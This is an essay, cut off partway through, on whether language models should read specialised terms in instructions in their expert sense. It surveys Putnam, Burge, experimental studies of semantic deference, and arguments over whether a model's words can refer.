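# Should language models defer to experts when interpreting specialised terms in instructions?

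## How can experts fix the meaning of a word that everyone uses?

People direct large language models mostly by writing instructions in ordinary prose. Many of those instructions contain words, such as "malignant" and "creditworthy", that most speakers understand only in part, often including the person giving the instruction. Specialists or the law have settled exactly what these words apply to. Whether a model should read them as the specialists do is a practical question, but it depends on an older question in the philosophy of language about what makes a word apply to some things and not to others.

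Suppose two readers with the same hospital records are told to "list the patients with malignant tumours". The first thinks "malignant" means deadly. She lists a man whose tumour is pressing on his brainstem and may well kill him, although the pathologist has classed it as benign, and she leaves out a woman with a small skin cancer on her nose that a surgeon expects to remove next week. The second reader uses the pathologists' criterion, which is roughly whether the tumour's cells invade surrounding tissue, so he lists the woman and leaves out the man. Both readers speak good English, and both would say they had followed the instruction.

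Philosophers call the set of things a word correctly applies to its *extension*, and the two readers have given "malignant" different extensions. The first relied on a *stereotype*, the typical features that ordinary speakers associate with a word, which may be incomplete or wrong. She may still have read the instruction correctly, because "malignant" may have both an *ordinary sense*, the meaning it carries in general use, and an *expert sense*, the meaning a specialist community or a legal text gives it. The instruction author (the person whose words she is following) may have had the ordinary sense in mind. She needs to learn more about tumours if the word has only one meaning, but more about the author if it has two.

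### Elms, gold and Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) attacked two assumptions that he thought nearly every earlier theory had shared. The first was that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that presupposes nothing outside the speaker. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. Together they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what her words apply to, so two speakers who are psychologically alike in every respect must give their words the same extensions. Putnam argued against the assumptions by finding cases where this fails.

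Putnam's simplest example was his own ignorance of trees. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong, given what his own word meant.

When Putnam used the word "elm", it had a sharp enough boundary, though he did not know where that boundary was. If the word had merely been vague, beeches would have counted as elms, or at least as borderline elms, and they count as neither. Putnam made this point himself ("Cooperation isn't vagueness"), but it is the part of his argument that retellings most often omit.

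Putnam argued that a community can share a word even though only some of its members can tell what it applies to, and he called this the *division of linguistic labour*. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others of selling them, and others of telling whether something is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word, but hardly anyone has to learn the test, because the rest can go to those who know it when in doubt. He argued that an average speaker who learns such a word learns nothing that fixes its extension, the set of things it applies to. Only the state of the whole community, including its experts, does that. Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has some words of this kind, though he did not think all words were like this and gave "chair" as an exception. He thought philosophers had treated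 words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, when some are more like steamships, which need a crew.

Putnam also used his most famous case, Twin Earth, to argue that a word can have different extensions for two speakers whose mental states are the same. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like this one, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but another compound, XYZ, which nobody could distinguish from water at normal temperatures and pressures. The inhabitants speak English and call it "water". Putnam imagined one speaker on each planet in 1750, when no chemist on either could have told the two liquids apart, and gave both speakers the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. He held that the Earth speaker's "water" applied to H2O and the other's to XYZ, in 1750 as much as in 1950.

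Putnam argues that "water" had the same extension before anyone knew the chemistry, because of how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", conveying that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. The lesson fails if the glass holds something else, such as gin. People have to investigate whether something is the same liquid, which may take centuries, and they may later reverse their conclusions. So the sample fixes the extension, and the familiar description (clear, tasteless, quenches thirst) only helps people find samples.

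Experts play no part in the Twin Earth example. Putnam (1973) points out in *Meaning and Reference*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, that neither planet had experts on water in 1750. Twin Earth is evidence that the physical world helps to fix extensions, while the elm and gold ring examples are evidence that other people do. Experts do matter in a variant where only a metallurgist can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, Twin Earth makes its pans from molybdenum, and its people have swapped the two names. Ordinary speakers on the two planets may again be alike in mind while their word "aluminium" applies to different metals, but a metallurgist from either planet could easily detect the difference.

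On Putnam's view, experts are the people best placed to discover what counts as gold, but they do not decide it, and even the best experts of an age can get it wrong. He thought the Greek word for gold applied to the same things in Archimedes' day as "gold" does now. A piece of metal that passed every ancient test but would fail a modern one was therefore never gold, and Archimedes would have been mistaken to call it so. This account suits metals better than it suits some other words, as Putnam partly recognised. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have a common cause, while others have turned out to share only a cluster of symptoms. Where there is no hidden structure to discover, Putnam held that superficial characteristics determine what the word applies to, which makes it much less clear what special authority an expert has over it.

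Putnam also argues that lay speakers have obligations, which bears on the tumour lists. Somebody who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", however much zoologists know about tigers. Speakers must know the stereotype associated with a word, even though the stereotype can be false. Pure gold is yellow, but Putnam tried to illustrate this point by saying that it is nearly white and that jewellery looks yellow because of the copper in it. His mistake supports the point better than the example would have if it were true, because nobody infers that he was using "gold" to mean some other metal.

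The second concerns the idea that a word has one sense for scientists and another for everybody else. Putnam rejected a critic's suggestion that a lemon's genetic code matters only when "lemon" is a scientific term, and that in daily life anything that looks and tastes enough like a lemon is one. He thought the everyday word already refers to things by their real nature, whether or not the speaker knows what that nature is. A person buying a gold ring wants gold, not just something that fits their idea of gold. If "malignant" works like that, the first reader's list is wrong. But Putnam also allowed that the properties that count as important depend on people's interests, so "water" may mean the chemically pure substance in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. His theory therefore does not justify applying the scientific standard every time.

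### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, removed the hidden structure altogether and left only the community. His argument has three steps.

A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

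In the second step Burge keeps the man the same but imagines a different community around him. The man's body, medical history and pains are unchanged, and he has heard and spoken the same words up to the moment he consults the doctor. But in this community physicians, lexicographers and informed laypeople apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments as well as to inflamed joints, so the man's use of the word, which was a mistake in the first step, is now standard.

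In the third step, Burge interprets the man in the imagined community as having no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, the man has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* calls the wider condition "tharthritis" and says the man has a true belief about it. So on Burge's interpretation, the man has a false belief about arthritis in the first community and a true belief about tharthritis in the second, even though he is physically the same in both.

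Burge's argument goes beyond Putnam's in two ways. It explicitly covers what people think as well as what their words apply to, and his two situations differ in linguistic practice, not chemistry. *Semantic externalism* is the general view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Burge's version is called social externalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the position that the contents of our beliefs and intentions depend essentially on the norms of our social environments.

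The arthritis case supports less authority for specialists than one might expect. Burge stressed that a standard, *non-technical* dictionary definition of "arthritis" excludes the thigh, and that the patient could have learned this from any dictionary. The patient therefore disagrees with his doctor, the dictionary and the informed public. This is good evidence that a speaker who is out on his own does not set the meaning of a public word, but it leaves open whose usage prevails when specialists use a word in one way and a large, settled public uses it in another. The elm case leaves the same question open, because it involves people who cannot tell elms from beeches, not a rival lay practice of calling beeches "elms". There may well be a rival lay practice for "malignant".

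Some philosophers reject Burge's third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Crane argued in 1991 that the patient has the same concepts in both communities because his dispositions are the same. On this view, he had the concept of tharthritis all along, and Burge was wrong to credit him with a belief about arthritis. The patient's reaction to the doctor counts somewhat against this, because he drops his claim rather than protesting that he meant something wider and was right. Crane could answer that the patient learned that he had chosen the wrong word for a true belief, and Burge's story does not rule this out.

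This disagreement matters to anyone trying to carry out an instruction as its writer wishes. Suppose the person who wrote the tumour instruction also thinks that "malignant" means deadly. If Burge is right, she wants a list of the malignant tumours and has a false belief about which ones they are, whereas if Crane is right, she wants a list of the deadly ones and has used the wrong word to ask for it.

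Philosophers have mostly sympathised with the externalists. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now". That is an exaggeration, since externalism has critics, but the burden of argument is on them. Other critics question the method, doubting that intuitions about imaginary patients reveal much about belief or meaning. Experiments with ordinary speakers can partly address this doubt.

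### Deferring about words and deferring about facts

In the surgery, the doctor corrects the man's use of a word, and then the man asks a question about his leg. Thuns, in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, distinguishes the two kinds of reliance involved. *Semantic deference* is letting other speakers' use or understanding of a word determine what one's own word means. *Epistemic deference* is accepting other people's judgement about what is true.

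People can defer to experts about the facts without deferring to them about what words mean, and vice versa. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes how large numbers of people reject the expert consensus on climate change, vaccines and economics. Those people are refusing epistemic deference, but they generally use "vaccine" in the same sense as immunologists, since otherwise they would not be contradicting them. Conversely, the first reader of the hospital records might believe every pathology report and still use "malignant" for the tumours that kill people.

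Readers of Putnam can easily confuse relying on experts for facts with relying on them for the meaning of a word. A woman who takes her ring to a jeweller relies on him for a fact about the ring, much as she might rely on a friend at the window to tell her whether it is raining, and nothing about the meaning of "gold" follows from that. Putnam makes the stronger claim that the community, experts included, fixes the extension of her word *before* she asks anybody. The arthritis case isolates this claim better, because the doctor can tell that the man doesn't have arthritis in his thigh without examining it. The philosopher Michael McKinsey, retelling the story, rightly describes the patient as deferring to his doctor's "linguistic authority".

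Speakers can also defer to different things. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* treats semantic deference as a disposition to use words in line with the norms of one's community, together with a willingness to accept correction. It distinguishes deferring to current usage, to the current experts in a field, and ultimately to the nature of the thing. Putnam's gold example belongs under the last of these, while Burge's arthritis example looks more like the first. Speakers sometimes disagree about deference too. *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, by De Brabanter and Leclercq, describes disputes in which people agree on the kind of deference a word calls for but not on what exactly settles its meaning, and deeper disputes in which they disagree even on the kind. A *deferential intention* is the intention to use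 a word with the meaning it has for others. Most instruction authors leave this intention implicit, if they have one, but an author who writes "malignant, in whatever sense the pathologists use it" makes it plain.

Deferring to experts is also different from agreeing with them. Two people might both apply "arthritis" only to inflamed joints, one because she has learned the definition and made it her own, the other because he uses the word for whatever doctors use it for. They would classify any list of ailments the same way. But if doctors widened the term for convenience, without having discovered anything new, the second person would change his usage when he heard. The first might keep hers and complain that doctors had started misusing the word.

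Burge's patient, by contrast, disagrees with the doctors about whether arthritis can occur in the thigh but still defers to them, as his response to correction shows. So agreement with experts is weak evidence that a speaker defers to them, and a single disagreement is weak evidence against it. Better evidence is what the speaker does when the experts' *usage* changes but the facts do not. If doctors announced that they had traced the thigh pain to the same disease process, both people might revise what they say, but that could be ordinary trust in a medical finding rather than deference about the word's meaning.

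### Whose usage does a model learn?

The way a language model learns words makes this distinction hard to ignore. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the first stage of training. Developers gather a very large body of text, including encyclopedias, academic articles, books and websites, and split it into short units called tokens. They then train the model to predict the next token in a stretch of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In a second stage, they train it to follow instructions, typically using sample instructions with suitable answers and people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

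Pathologists wrote some of the text in which "malignant" occurs, and novelists, journalists and patients wrote much of the rest. The prediction task doesn't favour the pathologist over the novelist, because a good predictor has to continue each writer's text as that writer would. The second stage adds the usage of the people who wrote and judged the sample answers, who may or may not have known what a pathologist means by the word. A model trained in this way might well produce the second reader's list of patients. It could do so because it treats the pathologists' usage as the standard, or only because medical text dominated the passages most like the request, and the list would look the same either way.

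## Do ordinary speakers mean what the experts mean?

If everyone who writes "malignant" means what pathologists mean by it, a model that follows the pathologists interprets the word correctly. Putnam and Burge gave reasons to think this is true of many words. But they argued from invented cases in which they chose how the characters reacted, and real speakers might react differently.

### The patient's change of mind

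Internalists hold that what a person means depends only on what is in that person's head, and they think the doctor's correction of Burge's patient has no bearing on what he meant before it. On their account, as on Crane's, the man already had a wider concept of his own and later adopted the doctors' narrower usage because he has to talk to doctors. Similarly, an Englishman in New York learns to call crisps "chips", and nobody supposes that his earlier beliefs about chips were false.

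Externalists reply that the two men take correction differently. If someone challenged the Englishman about a remark from his first day, he would explain that he had meant something else by "chips". The patient accepts that he was wrong. De Brabanter and Leclercq conclude that the patient wanted to use the word in its standard medical sense all along, so his claim was false when he made it. They also retell an example from the philosopher François Recanati. A student repeats his teacher's claim that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, knowing only that a synecdoche is some figure of speech. If the prose turned out to contain plenty of metaphors but no synecdoches, the student's statement would be false, whereas it would be true if he meant by "synecdoche" only what he understood by it.

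The student is an easier case for the externalist than the patient. He has almost no idea of his own about synecdoches, so there is nothing for his word to mean except what experts mean by it. The patient, however, has a fairly definite idea. An instruction author who thinks "malignant" means deadly is like the patient, which makes her harder to interpret than someone who has only heard that malignancy is a property of tumours.

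A better argument for externalism starts from how the patient acquired his other beliefs. Years ago a doctor told him that he had arthritis in his wrists, and he believed it. If his word "arthritis" expressed a private concept, then what he believed was not quite what the doctor had told him, and he has similarly misunderstood every leaflet about arthritis he has read since. Internalists can answer that the two concepts overlap enough for practical purposes. That is probably true in most conversations about wrists, but internalists who give this answer concede that the patient and the doctor were never talking about exactly the same thing.

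Some externalists think that the patient's willingness to accept correction was never relevant. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, point out that Burge stipulates a different meaning for "arthritis" in his imagined community, and that his argument doesn't require anyone to defer. People who distrust doctors and take their medical opinions from a religious guru still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch also question who counts as an expert. A leading rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin knows a great deal about the disease but nothing about the English word. An English-speaking one might use a Latin term at work and be careless with "arthritis". If only experts who use the English word correctly count, then something other than those experts must already have settled what correct use is.

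This seems right as an objection to making deference a condition on each speaker. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a lay speaker and a doctor share a meaning, which Cappelen and Deutsch accept. On their view, a model could still consult medical usage to find out what "arthritis" applies to, but only as good evidence of a meaning the whole community shares.

### Onions and lilies

In the early 1980s, the philosopher of biology John Dupré challenged a different assumption in Putnam's account, that everyday words and scientific classifications pick out the same groups of things and scientists are just better at finding the boundaries. Dupré argued that in biology the groups often differ. The lily family, as botanists then defined it, included onions and garlic, but a gardener who asks for lilies doesn't want onions. Gardeners group plants by their flowers and their use in a border,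 while botanists group them by descent. Both groupings follow real similarities among plants, so the difference doesn't come from gardeners' ignorance of botany. Dupré saw no reason to call one the true classification and the other a rough attempt at it. Botanists have since moved onions out of the lily family, which didn't require greengrocers to change their labels.

If Dupré is right, a lay word can have a legitimate extension that differs from the one specialists give it. In *Water is not H2O*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg explains why this is a problem for externalists, who say that people discover by empirical research what their ordinary words apply to. Research into a scientific kind can show what an ordinary word applies to only if the ordinary kind matches the scientific one.

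Dupré has shown that lay and expert classifications can differ without anybody being mistaken, but whether they do has to be settled word by word. His argument doesn't apply to Putnam's elms, because gardeners and botanists draw that boundary in roughly the same place. In other cases, the public adopted the experts' classification. English speakers once called whales fish, and most of them stopped when zoologists objected. "Malignant" may be a word that lay people and experts apply differently without either being wrong. Someone planning hospice beds has a good reason to group tumours by whether they will kill the patient, and that grouping doesn't match the pathologist's.

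### What people call water

*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recounts how arguments like Twin Earth led many philosophers to abandon the view that the descriptions speakers associate with a word determine what it refers to. Those arguments rely on intuitions that competent speakers are supposed to share, and psychologists can test whether speakers do share them.

Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested a strong form of psychological essentialism, the theory that people sort things by a hidden essence they believe each kind to have. If the theory holds for water, people's beliefs about H2O should largely decide which liquids they call "water". In four experiments, 159 undergraduates judged how much H2O there was in various liquids, only some of which people call "water". Neither the believed presence of H2O nor its believed proportion accounted well for which liquids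 get that name. Students put tea at 91% H2O and salt water at only 83%, even though people call salt water, but not tea, a kind of "water". The students were wrong about the chemistry (seawater is more than 96% H2O by weight), but this doesn't affect the result, because Malt was testing whether their beliefs guided their use of the word.

Philosophers and psychologists who think composition determines what is water have disputed this reading. One possible defence is that people call tea "tea" because that name is more informative, even if tea is also water. Their choice of name would then not show what "water" means. Malt also studied only real liquids, whereas Putnam's argument depends on what people would say after a surprising discovery.

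Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, asked 28 London undergraduates how seven words (cat, water, tiger, gold, bronze, lemon and oak) would apply after surprising discoveries. In one scenario, adapted from Putnam, scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. Putnam held that people would still call them cats, and would be right to. The students marked statements about a pet called Tibby as true or false. One was that she is a cat, though people had been wrong to think her a mammal, and another was that she is not a cat but a robot.

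Averaged over the seven words, students accepted the first statement 87% of the time, as Putnam would expect, but they also accepted the second 38% of the time, which he would not expect. In 31% of cases, the same student accepted both statements or rejected both, even though the two contradict each other on, for example, whether Tibby was a cat. When Tibby was the only robot among ordinary cats, students accepted that she was a cat about half the time, whereas Putnam's view predicts that people will say she was never one.

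Braisby and colleagues took the contradictory answers as a sign that the students were shifting between senses of the words. But the second experiment makes me-too confusion a serious rival explanation.

A student confused in this way agrees with each statement that sounds plausible. With 37 new students, two practice items and a random order of scenarios, acceptance of the statement that Tibby is not a cat fell to 23%, and the matching answers fell to 15%. Of the 37, 27 said that nobody could consistently give both statements the same answer. Students who had noticed two senses of "cat" should have said that it was possible. Some may have moved between senses without noticing, but robot cats from Mars are also hard to think about. Externalists have disputed whether the study tests their view, and some later experiments with lay speakers have favoured externalism.

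Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave people a way to say that a word has two senses. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some participants read a version of Twin Earth, and others read parallel stories about gold and tigers. They then chose one of three statements. For the water story the results were:

| Statement | Share choosing it |
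|---|---|
| The liquid is water | 21% |
| The liquid is not water | 25% |
| In one sense it is water, but in another it is not truly water | 54% |

Only a quarter gave the answer that philosophers had treated as obvious. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold (68%) and for tigers (42%, against 37% who said the animals were not tigers). When the liquid neither looked nor behaved like water, 81% said it was not water, so people weren't choosing the two-sense answer just because it was offered. In a follow-up with 182 people, those who read about the lookalikes rated the two halves of the statement separately on a seven-point scale. On average, they agreed only mildly with both (4.73 and 4.39, where 4 is the midpoint).

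The next experiment is closer to interpreting instructions because it put the word inside a rule. Tobia and colleagues told some of their 456 participants about a university rule that science students must receive water for a practical test, and told others about a town rule against making home pools of water without approval. Participants were more willing to count the alien liquid as water under the town's rule than under the university's. The effect was modest, and context explained about 4% of the variation in the ratings. It appeared again in a less exotic case, a genetically modified salmon, which people were more willing to call salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory.

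A defender of Putnam can say that the participants were speaking loosely, as someone might call a plastic duck a duck. Tobia and colleagues reply with earlier findings about a mother who has no feeling for her children. People say that she is clearly a mother in one sense but not in another, and they don't mean that she is a mother only in a manner of speaking. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that "water" works like "mother".

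Another defence is that the public ought to defer to experts on the word "water", so public opinion about it is poor evidence. Tobia and colleagues tested a version of this by giving the salmon story to 193 graduate students, nearly all at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, who answered much as the online sample had. But two thirds of them were studying economics, politics or sociology. As they were well-educated laypeople, their answers are weak evidence of what a fish geneticist would call the fish.

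The wording of the stories is a bigger worry. Tobia and colleagues borrowed the Twin Earth stories from another researcher to avoid biasing them, but each ends with scientists reporting that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". That could easily lead readers to separate a scientific sense from an everyday one. The same statement would be false of the tumour records, because the difference between benign and malignant affects treatment. People might be much less willing to keep using a word in its everyday sense when ignoring the experts could hurt somebody.

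### Asking people to defer

None of those experiments asked people whether they would defer to an expert. Nick Braisby, first author of the robot-cat study, took up that question in two later papers. *Deference in Categorisation* (Braisby, 2001) argues that essentialism implies people should defer to experts when they classify things, an implication few had tested. *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (Braisby, 2003) reports three experiments. The first identified borderline examples of chemical kinds, which the other two used. Those two showed limited deference to experts and some deference to non-experts.

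Deference to non-experts is awkward for Putnam, since someone who defers to anybody is not treating chemists as the authority on a chemical word. People may defer only out of politeness, or because they are unsure about a borderline case. Braisby's own explanation is that people sometimes classify by microscopic structure and sometimes by appearance and function, so a chemist's opinion would be relevant only some of the time.

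Even a clean result here is hard to interpret. Someone who changes her mind because a chemist says a sample is not water may be showing epistemic deference about the sample or semantic deference about the word. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* argues that if speakers treat a thing's nature as the final authority on its name, this is evidence that its nature fixes what the name means. Accepting one chemist's verdict on one sample is much weaker evidence of that.

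People may also misjudge how much they rely on others. In the four experiments in *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (2014), Kominsky and Keil found that children and adults overestimate what they know about word meanings because they underestimate how much they depend on outside sources to settle exactly what a word refers to. The effect was stronger in young children. Adults knew that outside knowledge was available. They were also well calibrated on a different language task, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result.

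This lends some support to Putnam's division of linguistic labour. It also means that someone writing an instruction will often not realise that she only partly understands a word, so she won't think to add "as the pathologists define it". She may also not realise that other laypeople use the word differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Piantadosi and Kidd, with colleagues at Berkeley, used similarity ratings and judgements about features to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. People were generally unaware of the variation. "The ordinary sense" of a word may therefore be a cluster of similar senses, and a model that rejects the expert sense still has to choose among them.

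### Which words belong to the experts?

The evidence suggests sorting words by whether laypeople have their own way of using them that could compete with the experts'. "Sarcoidosis", the name of an inflammatory disease, has only one sense, which specialists govern. Most people who have heard the word know only that it is some illness, so an instruction to exclude patients with sarcoidosis can hardly mean anything except what doctors mean. The support for this is mainly an argument like Recanati's, that a speaker with almost no idea of her own must be borrowing someone else's. Braisby and colleagues and Tobia and colleagues tested household words, so their results neither support nor undermine this claim. I still expect it to hold up, because I can't easily see what the rival meaning would be.

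"Water" has two senses in current use, one based on composition and the other on look and use. This claim has the best experimental support of any in the sorting. Most of Tobia and colleagues' participants either endorsed both senses or chose the everyday one, and the setting of a rule shifted their answers. But the experiments covered only a few words, nearly all of them names for natural substances and animals, and the participants were mostly American internet workers and students. "Malignant" and "creditworthy" probably belong with "water", because people used the ideas of a deadly growth and a person who pays his debts before pathologists and lenders wrote down their criteria. That is an inference from how the words are used, since neither appeared in these experiments.

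The word "game" has no recognised experts. De Brabanter and Leclercq, following Wittgenstein, hold that its meaning depends on how the whole community uses it, not on a definition. Economists have a technical sense of "game", but people don't consult game theorists about whether solitaire is one. For some words, people may not even rely on the community's usage. De Brabanter and Leclercq imagine two parents arguing over whether their son is a "geek", each with a private idea of what a geek is. Experiments give this part of the sorting some indirect support. *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership* found that people tend to treat membership of animal categories as all or nothing and membership of artefact categories as a matter of degree. We would expect this if people thought there was a hidden fact for experts to discover about tigers but not about chairs.

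Speakers can differ in how closely their use of a word matches the experts'. A rheumatologist's daughter may have only ever heard "arthritis" used correctly, while another family may have used it for any ache in the limbs for three generations. On Burge's argument, both families are talking about the same disease. The experiments make this less certain when a lay usage is old, settled and useful to the people who use it.

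## Can a language model's words take their meaning from experts?

Suppose the model that received the tumour instruction adds "Mrs Hall's tumour is malignant" to its list. If a nurse had written this, her word would get its meaning from the community she belongs to, including pathologists, whether or not she could define it. The model's case is less clear. Some philosophers think its "malignant" can borrow a meaning as Putnam's "elm" did, and others think it has no meaning. They mostly argue about *reference*, the relation between a word and the thing or kind it is about.

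### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with two copies of one sentence. Ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants' trail is neither true nor false, because it isn't about Peano, though a passer-by can read it as if it were.

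A sceptic compares language models to the ants, because a model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple, and the arrangement of symbols in a text doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply by asking what Luke has that the ants lack. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano before reading a one-sentence article that credited Peano with the proof. He has had no contact with Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. Even so, his message is a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. So neither accurate knowledge of Peano nor experience of him can explain why Luke's word refers to him.

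They argue that the word instead gets its reference from its *natural history*, the chain of uses that runs from the sentence Luke read, through earlier speakers, back to Peano. For words like "elm", deference to living experts also helps determine what the word refers to. A model trained on Luke's article takes in a string with exactly the same history. It therefore doesn't need to know anything about Peano either, and its "Peano" refers to Peano provided that the model belongs to the community whose uses go back to him.

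Much depends on that proviso, and Mandelkern and Linzen "make no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words refer. They think models appear to belong to our linguistic community, since models converse in fairly ordinary ways. A critic might say that members of a community must draw the inferences other members draw, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models should be good at that, because they learn connections between words. Intention is harder to establish. Luke intends, without ever having thought about it, to use "Peano" for whoever his community uses it for. A child can have this thin intention without being able to describe it, while an ant cannot have it at all. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have it.

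They end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. He somehow learns to use it competently, and most people would say that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference, but it is weaker evidence about models. Izzy is a human being who writes "Get me out of here!", so readers will assume that he intends things, and whether a model does is in doubt.

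Mandelkern and Linzen also accept a reviewer's suggestion that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because so many kinds of people wrote its training text. This could leave the reference of its words indeterminate, as they think it sometimes is for people. That hardly matters for "Peano", but it matters a good deal for "malignant", which pathologists and novelists use differently. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that the model's word has a meaning, but not that it has the experts' meaning.

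### Why H2O and not oxygen?

In the main published reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues against what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's natural history settles its reference without help from speakers' intentions. He notes that Mandelkern and Linzen don't quite endorse this view but treat it as a promising way to argue that models' words refer.

His argument relies on a theory that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a difference between them. For example, paresis is a late complication of syphilis that occurs in about one in ten people who leave the disease untreated. If John got paresis and José and Maryan did not, we can explain this by saying that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't. The explanation is satisfactory even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, because it cites a difference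 between John and the other two.

A naive externalist can say that "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than to XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, because H2O has figured in the Earth word's history and XYZ has not. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to *oxygen*. H2O contains oxygen, so oxygen has been present at every point in the word's history where H2O has.

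Ostertag tries four repairs, A1 to A4. According to A1, uses of "water" trace back to H2O but not to oxygen. This is false, because whatever traces back to H2O also traces back to oxygen.

According to A2, ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who are disposed to say "water" exactly when H2O is present. But oxygen is present on all the same occasions, so A2 doesn't distinguish the two substances. A3 does, by adding that chemists say "water" only in the presence of pure H2O, since there is no such link between the word and pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which isn't pure H2O. A4 therefore restricts the claim to chemists' scientific communications, with the assumption that ordinary speakers defer only to those.

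Ostertag finds two faults in A4. First, a theory that does without beliefs and intentions has no obvious way to explain how a layperson's deference picks out what chemists mean by "water" in the laboratory rather than at lunch. Second, even in the laboratory, "water" has no single extension for a layperson to borrow, because its use there varies. Ostertag quotes Weisberg on a chemist who needs more warm water for a bath that keeps a reaction at a steady temperature. Her assistant will rightly bring water with the usual mixture of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element). If she were running an experiment very sensitive to isotopes, the assistant would take the same request differently.

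This seems to show that history alone can't fix what a word refers to, but the problem applies to people as much as to models. English speakers use "water" to mean water and not oxygen, so something besides causal contact must make the difference. Putnam proposed that people taught the word as a name for whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the community settled long ago what a word refers to and that newcomers inherit the result. Luke, for example, didn't have to work out whether "Peano" names a man or the man's left arm.

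Ostertag would then ask how a newcomer inherits a word's reference. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle stops a model's words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, as Cappelen and Deutsch maintain. He doubts that either is true.

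The failure of A2, A3 and A4 is also a problem for simply telling a model to use words as experts do. Chemists use "water" in more than one way, so this instruction doesn't determine how the model should use the word until somebody specifies which of those uses is meant.

### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the intentions required. They begin with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everybody else can see. Most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention settled the meaning of "bat", even though a true reading was available and her listeners would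 naturally choose it. They argue that the same holds for language in general, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes determine which one it belongs to.

They hold that borrowing a word is no exception. They describe Mandelkern and Linzen as relying on "weak deference", the view that a word has its conventional meaning if its user acquired it by interacting with a community that used it that way. They object with an example from Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark has acquired the word from the community, but he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark by that name.

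The aardvark example shows that acquiring a word from others isn't enough to inherit its meaning if the speaker intends to use it differently. It doesn't clearly show that every borrower must intend to use the word as others do. Having no contrary intention might be enough, in which case a model that has never renamed anything could inherit meanings by default. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that a string produced without any intention is no more meaningful than the ants' trail.

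They don't set the bar for intention very high. An implicit intention, as they use the term, is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita intends to talk about the animal because a thought containing her concept of that animal leads her to speak. Their reasons for thinking that models lack even this are mostly technical:

- Software splits text into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, which loses information about which strings are meaningful units. It then gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind.
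- The same design of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language.
- Training adjusts a model to predict tokens. If it has beliefs and intentions, they are about tokens.
- A model picks each token partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

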